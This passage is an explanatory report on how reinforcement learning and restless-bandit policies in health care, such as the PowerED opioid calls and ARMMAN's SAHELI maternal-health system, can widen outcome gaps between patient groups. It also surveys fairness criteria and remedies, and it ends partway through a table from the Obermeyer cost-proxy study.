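# How reinforcement learning can widen gaps between patient groups, and what can be done about it

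## When does a treatment policy count as widening a gap between patient groups?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a type of machine learning in which a system learns to choose actions that maximize a numerical reward over time. In health care, researchers have applied it to drug dosing in intensive care, ventilator settings, reminder messages and the allocation of scarce staff. The reward is usually an average over all patients, so a policy can increase it by mostly benefiting one group while leaving other patients further behind. Whether a policy counts as widening a gap depends on the comparison used to judge it.

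### One weekly decision

*An Automatically Adaptive Digital Health Intervention to Decrease Opioid-Related Risk* (Piette, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) describes a Michigan trial that has all the parts of an RL problem. The 228 patients had come to one of two emergency departments in pain and reported some recent misuse of opioid painkillers. Each week for twelve weeks, a program named PowerED picked one of three contacts for each patient: a recorded motivational call of under five minutes, a longer recorded call, or a 20-minute live call with a counsellor. Without the longer recording, the problem is a weekly choice between a recording that costs almost nothing and a counsellor whose time is limited.

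The *state* is the information available when the system makes a choice. For PowerED, this included the patient's misuse score at enrolment, the number of sessions so far, and recent answers to automated phone questions about pain. The *action* is the type of contact. The *reward* is the number the system is designed to maximise, as a stand-in for what its designers want. PowerED based its reward on a weekly risk score from 1 to 7, with lower scores giving higher rewards. The score was built from patients' own reports of taking more opioids than prescribed, taking someone else's, or taking them for other troubles such as poor sleep. A *policy*, written π, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *value* of a policy, V(π), is the expected total reward from following it.

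PowerED began with equal probabilities for the three types of contact and adjusted them as results came in. Live calls fell from 33.5 per cent of choices in the first five weeks to 16.4 per cent after week 125, while patients' risk scores improved. Part of the fall occurred because the program was designed to choose a recording over a live call when both had the same predicted result.

PowerED's algorithm was a *contextual bandit*. A bandit is the simplest RL problem, in which each choice earns a reward but does not change later states. The fuller model is the *Markov decision process*, where this week's call also alters the condition in which the patient arrives next week, so that an expensive call now may pay off only in a month. (Restless bandits, a model for sharing a few interventions among many people, also let each person's state change in weeks when nobody calls.)

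PowerED learned *online*, by trying contacts on real patients. Most healthcare RL is *offline*, meaning that it learns only from records of past decisions, because unsafe experiments on patients are unacceptable (Zhao, 2026, *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*). Nobody has seen the new policy in use, so researchers have to estimate its value from data that a different policy produced, which is called off-policy evaluation.

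A treatment policy differs from a risk score, which only predicts. Fletcher, Nakeshimana and Olubeko (2021), in *Addressing Fairness, Bias, and Appropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, describe a 1990s algorithm that predicted which pneumonia patients would die within 30 days, so that a hospital could send the low-risk ones home. It rated patients with asthma as low risk. They did die less often, because people used to breathing trouble sought care sooner, but they were also more fragile, so sending them home would have been a bad decision even though the prediction was correct. A policy needs an estimate of what each action would change. Its decisions also have consequences, so fairness can apply to the decisions or to their results. Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, call these action fairness, where similar people get similar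 decisions, and outcome fairness, where the results of those decisions fall evenly across groups.

### Group values and the gap between them

Let V_g(π) be the average cumulative reward, or health outcome, that policy π gives the members of group g. A group here means patients who share a sensitive attribute such as race, sex, age or education. (The "groups" in Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, a training method for language models, are sets of answers to one prompt.) With two groups the gap is V_A(π) − V_B(π). If A makes up a share p of all patients, then

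V(π) = p · V_A(π) + (1 − p) · V_B(π).

Many different pairs of group values give the same V, so maximising V by itself leaves the gap free to go anywhere.

Suppose that under current practice, treatment succeeds for 70% of patients in group A and 60% in group B. A learned policy raises these rates to 80% and 62%. If the groups are the same size, the average success rate rises from 65% to 71%. Both groups do better, but the gap between them grows from 10 to 18 percentage points.

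The same pattern as in the invented numbers appears in pharmacy data. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used about 320,000 records to learn when to send patients a reminder that a prescription was ready. In the records, women picked up 73% of prescriptions and men 69%. Under the policy that maximised average pickup, the estimated rates were 80% for women and 73% for men, so both sexes gained but the gap grew from 4 to 7 percentage points. The increase is modest, and the estimates come from stored records rather than a rollout.

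People who object to a result like that may be making any of three complaints. *Harm* means that a group does worse than it did under the baseline. *Amplification* means that the gap is larger than under the baseline. *Inheritance* means that the policy leaves an existing gap unchanged. The table varies the invented example to show that harm and amplification can each occur without the other.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap | B harmed? | Gap amplified? |
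|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | | |
| Both gain, A more | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.18 | no | yes |
| A gains, B loses | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.22 | yes | yes |
| Both gain equally | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | no | no (inherited) |
| Both lose, A more | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.08 | yes | no |

The bottom row illustrates the standard warning against treating the gap as the only target, since the gap is smallest there but everyone is worse off. Someone who cares only about harm will see nothing wrong with 0.80 and 0.62, because both groups improved. The usual reply is that resources are scarce. If the counsellor hours behind A's ten-point gain could have gone to B, then B missed out on something, even though its own figure rose. Whether that counts as a harm depends on whether we compare B's result with what B had before or with what it could have had.

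Whether a gap widens also depends on the scale used to measure it. In the row where both groups gain equally, the difference in success rates stays at 0.10. The gap narrows when measured as the ratio of A's success rate to B's, which falls from 1.17 to 1.14, but widens when measured as the ratio of B's failure rate to A's, which rises from 1.33 to 1.50. This report uses differences unless a study reports something else.

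### Larger than what?

A claim that a policy amplifies a gap compares it with a second policy, which is easy to leave unstated. In the earlier example, 0.80 of group A and 0.62 of group B recovered, a gap of 0.18. The policy widened the gap compared with current practice, where it was 0.10. But if 0.65 of A and 0.40 of B would have recovered with no programme at all, the policy narrowed the gap from 0.25. And if the training data came from an earlier pilot with a gap of 0.18, the policy reproduced the gap in its data. The right baseline depends on the question. A hospital deciding whether to switch needs to compare the policy with current practice, while someone asking whether the learning step itself widened the gap needs to compare it with the training data.

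Published studies are not always explicit about the baseline they use to judge whether a gap widened. Besides studying pharmacy records, Guo and colleagues converted ordinary classification datasets into bandit problems, where the reward is 1 for guessing a person's label correctly. In a dataset of student grades with four possible answers, the gap between students with more and less educated parents rose from 0.021 to 0.138 after training. But the starting policy guessed at random, so it was right about a quarter of the time for both groups and the initial gap was close to zero. Almost any policy that learned something would have widened it. The pharmacy comparison deserves more weight because its baseline is an actual practice.

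In PowerED, the gap between patients at higher and lower starting risk shrank, but this result needs the same care. Risk scores improved most clearly among the patients with the highest misuse scores at enrolment, from an estimated 2.3 in the first week of the study to 1.30 after 120 weeks. Patients who began at lower risk showed no significant change, largely because most of their scores were already at the minimum. However, the baseline was the program's own early period, when it was choosing more or less at random, and Piette and colleagues left the trial's enhanced usual care arm out of this analysis. Black patients made up 37.5 per cent of the high-risk group and 13.9 per cent of the lowest-risk group, but the trend by race was not reported.

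One way to set the baseline is to build it into the measure. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) defines long-term fairness through the difference between groups in average expected *gain*, whereas most work compares levels. In the running example, A gains 0.10 and B gains 0.02. The difference of 0.08 is the amount by which the gap grows, from 0.10 to 0.18. Requiring equal gains therefore prevents a policy from amplifying the gap but allows it to inherit the existing one. Guo and colleagues offer a similar option, which is to maximise V(π) while keeping the gap below a limit set at the gap under the old policy.

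Groups often differ in health before any algorithm is used, and whether a policy may leave those gaps in place is a separate question from whether it widens them. *Learning through Capacity Awareness to Minimize Hospital Readmissions* (2026) reports that, in simulations of hospital discharge, a policy reduced disparities both in prediction error and in readmission costs adjusted for baseline health. The paper cautions that unadjusted costs need not become equal, since they also reflect social conditions and the resources patients have after discharge. Adjusting for baseline health isolates the policy's contribution but hides the full difference that patients experience. Reporting only the adjusted figure therefore in effect treats inherited gaps as outside the policy's responsibility.

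### Six fairness criteria

Six of the many formal definitions of fairness recur in work on health. In the weekly-call example, let Y = 1 mean that a patient would benefit from a live call and Y = 0 that the patient would not.

- *Demographic parity*: both groups receive live calls at the same rate, P(live | A) = P(live | B).
- *Equal opportunity*: the rates match among patients who would benefit, P(live | Y = 1, A) = P(live | Y = 1, B).
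- *Equalised odds*: the rates match among patients who would benefit and also among those who would not, so that both true positive and false positive rates are equal across groups.
- *Counterfactual fairness*: a patient's chance of a live call would be the same had that patient belonged to the other group, under a stated causal model.
- *Maximin*: choose the policy that maximises min(V_A, V_B), the value of the worse-off group.
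- *Nash welfare*: choose the policy that maximises the product V_A × V_B.

Demographic parity is the easiest to check, but it ignores need, so if one group is sicker, equal treatment rates give it too little care. Equal opportunity and equalised odds account for need, but they were developed for prediction problems where the true label eventually becomes known. In treatment it often doesn't. If a patient got the recording, we never see what a live call would have done, so Y is itself an estimate. Equalised odds is also hard to meet with a single cut-off. Fletcher and colleagues note that a diagnostic model has a different trade-off between missed cases and false alarms in each group, and no one threshold is best for both.

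Counterfactual fairness takes into account why the recorded information differs between groups. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing*, apply it to PowerED, whose state includes reported pain. They cite research finding that Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions despite greater sensitivity to pain. A policy that responds identically to identical reports would then send Hispanic patients too few counsellors. A counterfactually fair policy responds to what the patient would have reported as a member of another group. No one observes that report, so the method relies heavily on its causal model.

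Maximin and Nash welfare rank policies by their group values and don't constrain individual decisions. Suppose three policies give groups A and B 9 and 1 extra symptom-free days a month, 6 and 3, or 4 and 4. The total is highest for 9 and 1. Nash welfare, the product of the group values, is highest for 6 and 3 (18, against 9 and 16). Maximin ranks policies by the smallest group value, which is highest for 4 and 4. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Reuel and Ma, 2024) describes a formula that covers all three preferences. It gives a group with value x the utility x^(1−α)/(1−α), or log x when α = 1, and adds up the utilities. Setting α = 0 yields the plain total, α = 1 yields the same ranking as the product, and the rule approaches maximin as α grows without limit. The choice of α therefore reflects how much total benefit one would give up for equality, and the mathematics doesn't determine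 it.

Papers use "equal opportunity" for different requirements, and a policy can meet one while failing the others. Wang and colleagues use the term in the sense given above. *A Survey on Optimization and Machine Learning-Based Fair Decision Making in Healthcare* (Chen and Marrero, 2024) uses it for equal expected cumulative *reward* among qualified patients, and restates demographic parity in terms of reward as well. Bian and colleagues call a policy "action-equal opportunity" if it gives the same action probabilities to people with the same non-sensitive characteristics. Reuel and Ma found that definitions across fair RL are highly inconsistent, that some are mutually exclusive, and that authors often choose one without much justification.

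### Why equal treatment can produce unequal outcomes

The criteria can conflict under ordinary assumptions. Suppose groups A and B are the same size and there are enough counsellors for half of all patients. With a recorded call, treatment succeeds for 60% of patients in A and 50% in B. With a live call, the rates are 80% and 60%. The live call may help B less because more of its patients work shifts and cut the call short. Bian and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a job-training programme admits everyone on equal terms but transport and caregiving duties keep some participants from finishing.

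| Rule | Live calls in A | Live calls in B | Success in A | Success in B | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.625 |
| Equal benefit | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.667 | 0.567 | 0.10 | 0.617 |
| Equal outcomes | none | all | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |

If everyone got the recording, the gap would be 0.10. Giving both groups live calls at equal rates widens it to 0.15, because each call helps A twice as much as B. Keeping the gap at 0.10 requires giving B twice as many live calls as A, and closing it requires giving B all of them. A clinician could defend any of the policies in the table. Zhao argues more generally that equality of action, opportunity, benefit and health outcome imply different policies, especially when resources are scarce.

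Sometimes no allocation can produce equal outcomes. If recorded calls succeeded for 0.65 of group A, the gap could not close, because B's success rate cannot rise above 0.60 and A's could not fall below 0.65. Bian and colleagues give a formal condition for when equal outcomes are possible. When the same treatment is better for both groups, it must do at least as well in the worse-off group as the other treatment does in the better-off group. The numbers in the table just meet this condition.

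### Where a gap can enter

A gap can enter an RL system at four points.

- The objective: an average counts a success the same wherever it occurs, so resources flow to the patients in whom successes come most cheaply.
- The data: if records measure one group's illness badly or leave many of its members out, the system's estimates of what would help them will be wrong.
- Exploration: a system that learns online must try inferior options on someone, and those trials can fall unevenly or be too few in a small group to reveal what works there.
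- Feedback: giving a group less can reduce the benefit observed in it, which, as Zhao notes, can then justify giving it less again.

Reviews of the field have covered these points unevenly. Chen and Marrero screened 782 records on fair decision-making in health care, up to April 2024, and kept 103 papers. They sort bias into algorithmic bias (which covers the objective), data bias and publication bias, with no category for exploration or feedback. These categories suit the literature they found, since 17 papers build fairness into an algorithm with mixed-integer programming, a technique for one-off allocation and scheduling problems, and five do so with deep reinforcement learning. *Bias in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a review of healthcare applications, groups the remedies under data management, algorithm design and clinical understanding of the resulting policies. Reuel and Ma survey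 fair RL across all domains and find it mostly in recommendation systems, networks, traffic and robotics. The health work they describe is one study of vaccine allocation in a social network.

Zhao's review, the most recent, treats fairness as part of a broader shortage of evidence. Researchers have developed many RL policies for healthcare but tested few of them as interventions, and the policies in acute-care studies are commonly trained on one or two intensive-care databases. Most of the gaps these studies report are therefore differences between estimated values. These estimates are weakest for small groups, and Zhao warns that a noisy finding of parity in such groups is not evidence of equal effect.

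## Why does maximising average benefit direct scarce care to some groups over others?

Better data would not remove every cause of a widening gap. Most outreach programmes have too few staff to help everyone, whether they phone new mothers in India or patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. If such a programme knew exactly how each patient would respond to help, the policy with the highest average benefit would give each unit of help to the person who gains most from it.

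*Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Killian, Jain and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a diabetes programme that can send out three continuous glucose monitors a month. Some patients are comfortable with technology, and a monitor quickly lowers their blood sugar. Others also benefit, but need a monitor for about twice as long. The remaining patients dislike technology but are self-motivated, and improve with or without a monitor. To maximise total benefit, the programme sends its monitors to the quick responders. The slow responders fall behind, even though monitors would have worked for them too. Giving each group an equal share would not solve the problem, because some monitors would go to the self-motivated patients, who don't need them.

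### How a restless bandit ranks people

Killian and colleagues use a restless bandit to model this problem in a programme that phones people to keep them listening to recorded health messages.

1. At the start of each week, every person is in a state: listening (1) or not listening (0).
2. The programme chooses at most K of its N people to call.
3. Everyone, called or not, moves to a new state (hence "restless"), with probabilities that depend on the person, the current state and whether a call came.
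4. The programme earns a reward of 1 for each person who is listening, and the next week begins.

The goal is the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later weeks counting for somewhat less. With 100 people there are 2^100 combinations of states, so nobody computes the best policy exactly. Researchers mostly use a shortcut that the mathematician Peter Whittle proposed in 1988, which treats each person separately. Imagine that the programme receives a payment λ for every week in which it leaves a person alone. The *Whittle index* is the smallest payment that makes leaving the person alone as good as calling:

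W(s) = the smallest λ for which Q_λ(s, no call) = Q_λ(s, call).

Here Q_λ(s, a) is the expected total reward, including payments, from taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. Each week the programme calls the K people with the highest indices.

Suppose two women have stopped listening, and a call would raise either woman's chance of listening next week from 10% to 40%. One has her own phone and, once listening, continues each week with probability 0.9. The other shares a phone and continues with probability 0.5. Without further calls, the effect of a call on the phone owner shrinks by a factor of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 each week, so the call adds an average of 0.3 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 1.5 weeks of listening. For the woman who shares a phone, the factor is 0.4 and the call adds 0.5 weeks. These are their Whittle indices if we ignore discounting and assume that calls do less for women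 who are already listening. The phone owner gets three times the priority, even though both women respond equally well to the call, because having her own phone makes the effect last longer.

Calls go to the women with the highest index rather than being shared in proportion to it. If enough women have an index of 1.5 to fill the week's calls, women with a lower index get none, whether theirs is 0.5 or 1.4. Small differences in benefit had a similar effect in one of Killian and colleagues' simulations. Help raised an unwell person's chance of being well in the next round from 5% to 99% in group A, 95% in group B and 90% in group C, and the policy that maximised total benefit concentrated on A and B and left C well behind.

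### Why people who are passed over can stay passed over

A person's index can also fall while they wait. Li and Varakantham (2022), in *Efficient Resource Allocation with Fairness Constraints in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, describe people who never get to speak to a health worker and slide into a bad state. If help achieves little in that state, their index stays low and the programme keeps passing them over. The paper simulates 100 people over 1,000 rounds, with ten interventions per round. A Whittle index policy left almost half of the people without any intervention and chose 30% of the people more than 50 times each.

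Killian and colleagues' diabetes model has an extreme version of the bad state, in which patients drop out and never return. The programme cannot help them after that, so their index is zero. Without contact, 12.2% of patients aged 30 to 44 drop out each month, compared with 7.7% of those aged 55 to 64. After a year without contact, about 21 of every 100 younger patients would remain, compared with 38 of every 100 older ones. Monthly contact reduces the dropout rate to 3%. This feedback loop works through changes in the patients' own condition, so it can occur even if the algorithm stays the same. Retraining the algorithm on records that the policy has shaped can add another loop.

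The strength of the loop depends on the programme. Neglect makes people more likely to be passed over again only where delay makes help less effective. If help works better for people in a bad state, getting worse raises their priority.

### Splitting a budget between two groups

Changing the objective alone changes who gets help. Killian and colleagues give an example with two groups and two units of help to divide between them. With b units, group 1 has value V₁(b) = 2b + 1 and group 2 has value V₂(b) = 4(b + 1). With no help, group 2 is already better off than group 1 (4 against 1), and it also gains more from each unit (4 against 2).

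| Objective | Units to group 1 | Units to group 2 | V₁ | V₂ | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum total | 0 | 2 | 1 | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| Nash welfare | 1 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 11 | 24 |
| Maximin | 2 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 20 |

Without any help, the gap between the groups is 3. Maximising the total widens it to 11. Nash welfare widens it to 5, but lowers the ratio between the groups from 4 to about 2.7. Whether Nash welfare stops a gap from growing therefore depends on whether a hospital measures the gap as a difference or a ratio. Maximin reduces the difference to 1 and puts group 1 ahead, because help comes in whole units. Total benefit is 13 units when the total is maximised, 11 under Nash welfare and 9 under maximin.

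Killian and colleagues compute both fair splits by handing out the budget one unit at a time. For maximin they use *water-filling*, in which each unit goes to the group with the lowest average value at that point. In the example, group 1 starts at 1 and group 2 at 4, so group 1 gets the first unit and rises to 3. This is still lower than group 2's value, so group 1 also gets the other unit.

For Nash welfare, they use a greedy rule that gives each unit to the group whose value would grow by the largest *proportion*, since this raises the product most. The first unit would triple group 1's value, from 1 to 3, but only double group 2's, from 4 to 8, so it goes to group 1. The second unit would less than double group 1's value, from 3 to 5, so it goes to group 2.

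In a real programme, each group is its own restless bandit, so the programme first splits the budget between groups and then uses Whittle indices to choose people within each group. The exact values of V₁ and V₂ are too hard to compute, so Killian and colleagues substitute upper bounds. They prove only a loose limit on the error. For a group of 100 identical people with 20 interventions in each of 20 rounds, the error could be as large as 1,600, when the largest possible reward is 2,000. The case for these algorithms therefore rests mostly on how they perform in simulations.

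Nash welfare also favours small groups. Suppose one group has 10 people and another has 100, and helping a person raises their value from 1 to 2. Helping one person raises the small group's total by 10% or the large group's by 1%. With 11 units to give out, the greedy rule helps all ten people in the small group before anyone in the large one. Using group averages doesn't change this, because dividing by group size multiplies every possible product by the same constant. To correct for group size, Killian and colleagues copy people in the smaller groups until all groups are the same size, split the budget, and then scale each share back to the group's real size. In the example, one unit then goes to the small group and ten to the large one. The correction assumes that doubling both a group and its budget roughly doubles its value, which held in their experiments but which they did not prove.

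Maximin has a different weakness when help barely works for the worst-off group. Say V₁(b) = 100(b + 1) and V₂(b) = 0.01(b + 1), with ten units to share. Maximin gives all ten to group 2, whose value rises from 0.01 to 0.11. Group 1 stays at 100 when it could have reached 1,100, and the gap between the groups barely narrows.

### What fairer splits cost in simulations

Killian and colleagues compared these objectives in three simulated settings, each lasting 20 rounds. They measured inequality with the Gini index of the groups' average outcomes, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means one group has everything. The table compares the fair policies with the Whittle index policy that maximises total benefit.

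| Setting | People | Interventions per round | Reduction in Gini index | Loss of total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, five groups | 100 | 20 | 20-fold (maximin), 10-fold (Nash, size-corrected) | almost none |
| Maternal health, three groups | 200 | 60 | 2- to 4-fold | at most 15% |
| Diabetes, six groups by age and sex | 300 | 75 | 1.5- and 2.5-fold (maximin, in two of three versions) | almost none |

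Giving help to a group that the ranking excludes lowers the total benefit only slightly, partly because the groups that respond to help respond about equally well. In the synthetic setting, moving a unit of help from an unwell person in group A to one in group C reduces the chance of success from 99% to 90%. Group C then gets help that the ranking had denied it because of this small difference.

Fairness reduces total benefit more when groups respond very differently to help. The synthetic setting has two further groups, D and E, whose members have a 40% chance of being well with or without help. When Killian and colleagues increased the budget from 20 to 33, maximin gave much of it to D and E, and total benefit fell noticeably below the maximum. The size-corrected Nash policy gave the help to A, B and C instead. By contrast, *Outcome-Fair Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Stochastic Deadline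 Scheduling* (Sharma and Meshram, 2026), which scheduled jobs for two classes of users and guaranteed completion rates, found that the trade-off between fairness and profit shrank as capacity grew. More capacity eases the trade-off if it helps the group that is behind, but not if maximin gives the extra help to people who don't benefit from it.

The diabetes results depend on assumptions about who benefits. Killian and colleagues took background changes in blood sugar from insurance claims and dropout rates from a national prevention programme. No public data covered the effect of contact on blood sugar, so they assumed it was proportionally three times as strong for patients aged 55 to 64 as for those aged 30 to 44. Under that assumption, a response to contact raises the monthly chance of reaching healthy blood sugar by about 6 percentage points in the older group and 2 in the younger. But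 it reduces monthly dropout by about 9 points in the younger group and 5 in the older. A policy that maximised blood-sugar control would therefore tend to favour older patients, while one that maximised retention would tend to favour younger ones.

Their algorithms also assume that the programme already knows how each person will respond. *Group Fairness in Predict-Then-Optimize Settings for Restless Bandits* (Verma, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) covers the more realistic case where the programme has to learn this from data.

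### Guaranteeing attention instead of outcomes

A simpler remedy is to promise everyone some help. Li and Varakantham require that each person receive a minimum number of interventions in any period of a given length. Their algorithm follows the Whittle ranking until someone is about to miss that minimum, then gives that person the place of the lowest-ranked person on the list. In *Planning to Fairly Allocate*, Herlihy, Prins and colleagues instead set lower and upper limits on each person's probability of being chosen in each round.

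Such guarantees prevent complete neglect, and the programme doesn't have to decide which groups matter or what counts as an equal outcome. Li and Varakantham found that performance held up when the guarantee covered periods of 30 rounds or more. With 15-round periods, the guarantee took up much of the budget and performance fell considerably.

Killian and colleagues object that equal attention may not produce equal results. In the monitor example, guaranteeing each group a minimum share would mean giving monitors to self-motivated patients who don't need them, while slow responders would get their minimum and still not have enough. Their objection seems right when the programme knows which patients respond to what. When it doesn't, a minimum share is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on estimates of each group's benefit.

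In *Towards Fairness Constrained Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Singh, Tambe and Taneja propose a third option, which penalises a policy when the make-up of the group it selects differs from that of the whole population. They tested it on records from a maternal-care programme. Like demographic parity, it protects a group's share of help but does not account for need.

### Calls to mothers in India

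The first large trial of a restless bandit in public health took place in India, with the non-profit ARMMAN. ARMMAN's mMitra programme sends pregnant women and new mothers a recorded health message each week until the baby is a year old. About 90% of the women live below the World Bank's international poverty line. Roughly 22% drop out within three months, so health workers phone some of the women to encourage them to keep listening, but there are far too few workers to phone everyone.

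ARMMAN and a group of AI researchers built SAHELI, a system that picks which women to phone each week. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, report that it went into use in April 2022 and served more than 350,000 mothers. SAHELI uses the two-state model described above, with a reward of 1 for each week a woman is "engaged", meaning that she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. The system uses details she gives at enrolment, including her age, education, income and phone ownership, to predict how she will respond to a call.

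*Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) reports a seven-week test of an early version on 23,003 women. The researchers randomly divided the women into three equal groups. Women in the first group received calls from ARMMAN only if they requested them. In the second, health workers made about 225 calls a week in order of enrolment, a method called round robin. In the third, they made the same number of calls, but the restless bandit selected whom to call.

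Mate and colleagues added up how far engagement fell below its starting level each week. Over seven weeks, these engagement drops totalled 1,944 in the group without calls. The bandit group had 622 fewer, a reduction of 32% (p = 0.044). The round robin group had 101 fewer, or 5.2%, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.74). The bandit group had 28.3% fewer drops than the round robin group (p = 0.098). The evidence that calls helped when the bandit chose the women is therefore stronger than the evidence that the bandit chose better than round robin.

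The researchers had sorted women into 40 clusters by their expected behaviour. In the first week, the bandit called women from only four clusters, compared with 20 for round robin. All of its calls that week went to women who were not engaged, against 64% under round robin. By week seven, 31.2% of these disengaged women had become engaged, against 13.7% under round robin. Being disengaged raised a woman's priority, so the simplest form of the neglect loop did not occur. But the gain came from concentrating calls on the clusters most likely to respond, and selecting patients this way can also leave a group behind. Mate and colleagues reported results only for each trial group as a whole, not by income or education, so it is unclear whether gaps between women widened.

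ARMMAN's earlier approach trained a model to predict women's behaviour accurately and then ranked them. Its later system used *decision-focused learning*, which trains the model directly on how well the resulting choice of calls performs. In a trial with 9,000 women, decision-focused learning reduced engagement drops by 31% relative to no calls, while a version of the earlier two-stage approach reduced them by 10%. The new method still aims only to maximise total engagement.

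Engagement matters only if it improves health. In *Beyond Listenership*, Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025) enrolled 34,453 women in a randomised study and later surveyed some of those the algorithm had selected, along with similar women in the control group. The main results come from the first two of three cohorts, in which 30.6% of women took calcium after delivery with calls and 24.4% without (p = 0.041). For iron, the shares were 28.3% and 23.4% (p = 0.098). Scores also improved on a question about the baby's birth weight. However, the survey had 23 questions, and chance alone would produce about two differences at the 0.10 threshold that the iron result needs. The third cohort, in which women already listened more, showed no significant effect.

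The comparison may also overstate the benefit of the calls. The surveyed women in the intervention group had all answered a health worker's call, while the control group included women who might not have answered one. Dasgupta and colleagues matched women by Whittle index to make the groups comparable, but the index was not designed to measure willingness to answer the phone. The study makes a health benefit plausible, but the size of that benefit remains quite uncertain.

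### Whose listening counts?

SAHELI's reward gives every engaged woman equal weight, but ARMMAN's staff did not. Jain, Varakantham and colleagues (2024) interviewed the staff for *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* and learned that the algorithm was giving similar priority to women at very different risk of complications in pregnancy. ARMMAN scores this risk from 0 to 3, with one point each for low education, low income and not owning a phone, and has found that the score correlates strongly with health outcomes. Women at low risk have other sources of advice and support, so a call improves their health less, even if it increases their listening just as much.

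Changing the rewards by hand can still leave many high-risk women without calls. Jain and colleagues simulated a policy that earned the same reward for low-risk women whether or not they listened, so that calling them brought no gain, and kept the 0/1 reward for high-risk women. The new rewards moved calls towards the high-risk group, but 388 of its 597 women had no chance of getting one, because the algorithm still ranked women within the group by how much they would respond. Killian and colleagues' fair splits could have the same problem, because they too use ordinary Whittle indices inside each group.

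Jain and colleagues instead learned the rewards from experts' instructions, using *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers rewards that would explain a set of desired decisions. Nobody can write out ideal decisions for thousands of women, so an expert gives one general directive, such as moving calls from women with risk scores of 0 or 1 to women with scores of 2 or 3. A program then rewrites the record of past calls to follow the directive, choosing at random among the eligible women. The algorithm adjusts each woman's rewards until a Whittle index policy would probably produce the rewritten record. Finally, it simulates the coming weeks under the old and new rewards, and the expert decides whether to accept the change.

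In simulations using records of 2,127 women, with 71 calls a week, the learned rewards moved calls substantially towards high-risk women and left only seven of them with no chance of a call. High-risk women listened more, while lower-risk women received fewer calls and listened less. The effects on listening were often small, though. One directive raised calls to less educated women by 25% and their listening by 0.4%, and raised calls to women without their own phone by 54% and their listening by 1%. If these estimates are right, redirecting calls can distribute attention much more fairly while doing little to close a gap in engagement, let alone in health. Jain and colleagues said that more work was needed before deployment. The method also depends on the expert's judgement, since the algorithm would learn a bad directive as readily as a good one.

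Wang, Verma and colleagues (2022) report a more reassuring finding about the same programme in *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*. They compared the women who would be selected for calls by two algorithms, one using decision-focused learning and the other the two-stage approach. Under both, 94% of the selected women were below the poverty line. Average income and education did not differ significantly between the two selections, and the researchers concluded that their approach was not biased by income.

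This check is weak because 94% of the participants were below the poverty line, so a random draw would have produced about the same figure. Comparing two algorithms also cannot reveal a bias that they share. Even if the finding is correct, it is consistent with the complaint ARMMAN's staff made to Jain and colleagues, that similar priority is wrong when needs differ. An algorithm that gives poorer and less poor women similar priority passes a test for income bias.

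Women with their own phone made up 82% of those selected by decision-focused learning and 86% of those selected by the two-stage approach (p = 0.04). Wang, Verma and colleagues did not count lacking a phone as a sign of marginalisation, but ARMMAN includes it in its risk score. On that measure, decision-focused learning, which was better at maximising engagement, directed slightly more of its calls to women at higher risk.

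## What goes wrong when the data measure some patients worse than others?

A programme has to use records to estimate how ill its patients are and how much it would help them. The examples so far have mostly assumed that both are known, but records can be wrong in ways that differ between groups. The reward may measure something other than health, or an instrument may read too high for some patients. Clinicians may have chosen past treatments for reasons they did not record. A group may also have too few records to learn from. Any of these faults can direct care away from a group, even if the algorithm works exactly as designed.

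### Cost as a stand-in for need

US hospitals and insurers run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. They rely on commercial risk-scoring tools to find these patients, and by industry estimates the tools score roughly 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the inputs, outputs and objective of one widely used tool. They compared its scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

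The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. The researchers then simulated a selection without this difference by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two were equally ill at the margin. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

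The tool did not use race. Its developers had trained it to predict the next year's medical costs, and it did so about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, the demands of jobs and child care, lower trust in the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. The tool therefore gave some people low scores partly because they had not received care, which kept their spending low.

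A check for demographic parity would not have caught the problem, because Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and almost 18% of those selected. That was still far below their share based on illness.

To see how much the choice of target mattered, the researchers trained three new algorithms on the same data, each to predict a different outcome. The table describes the 3% of patients each algorithm ranked highest.

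| Outcome predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
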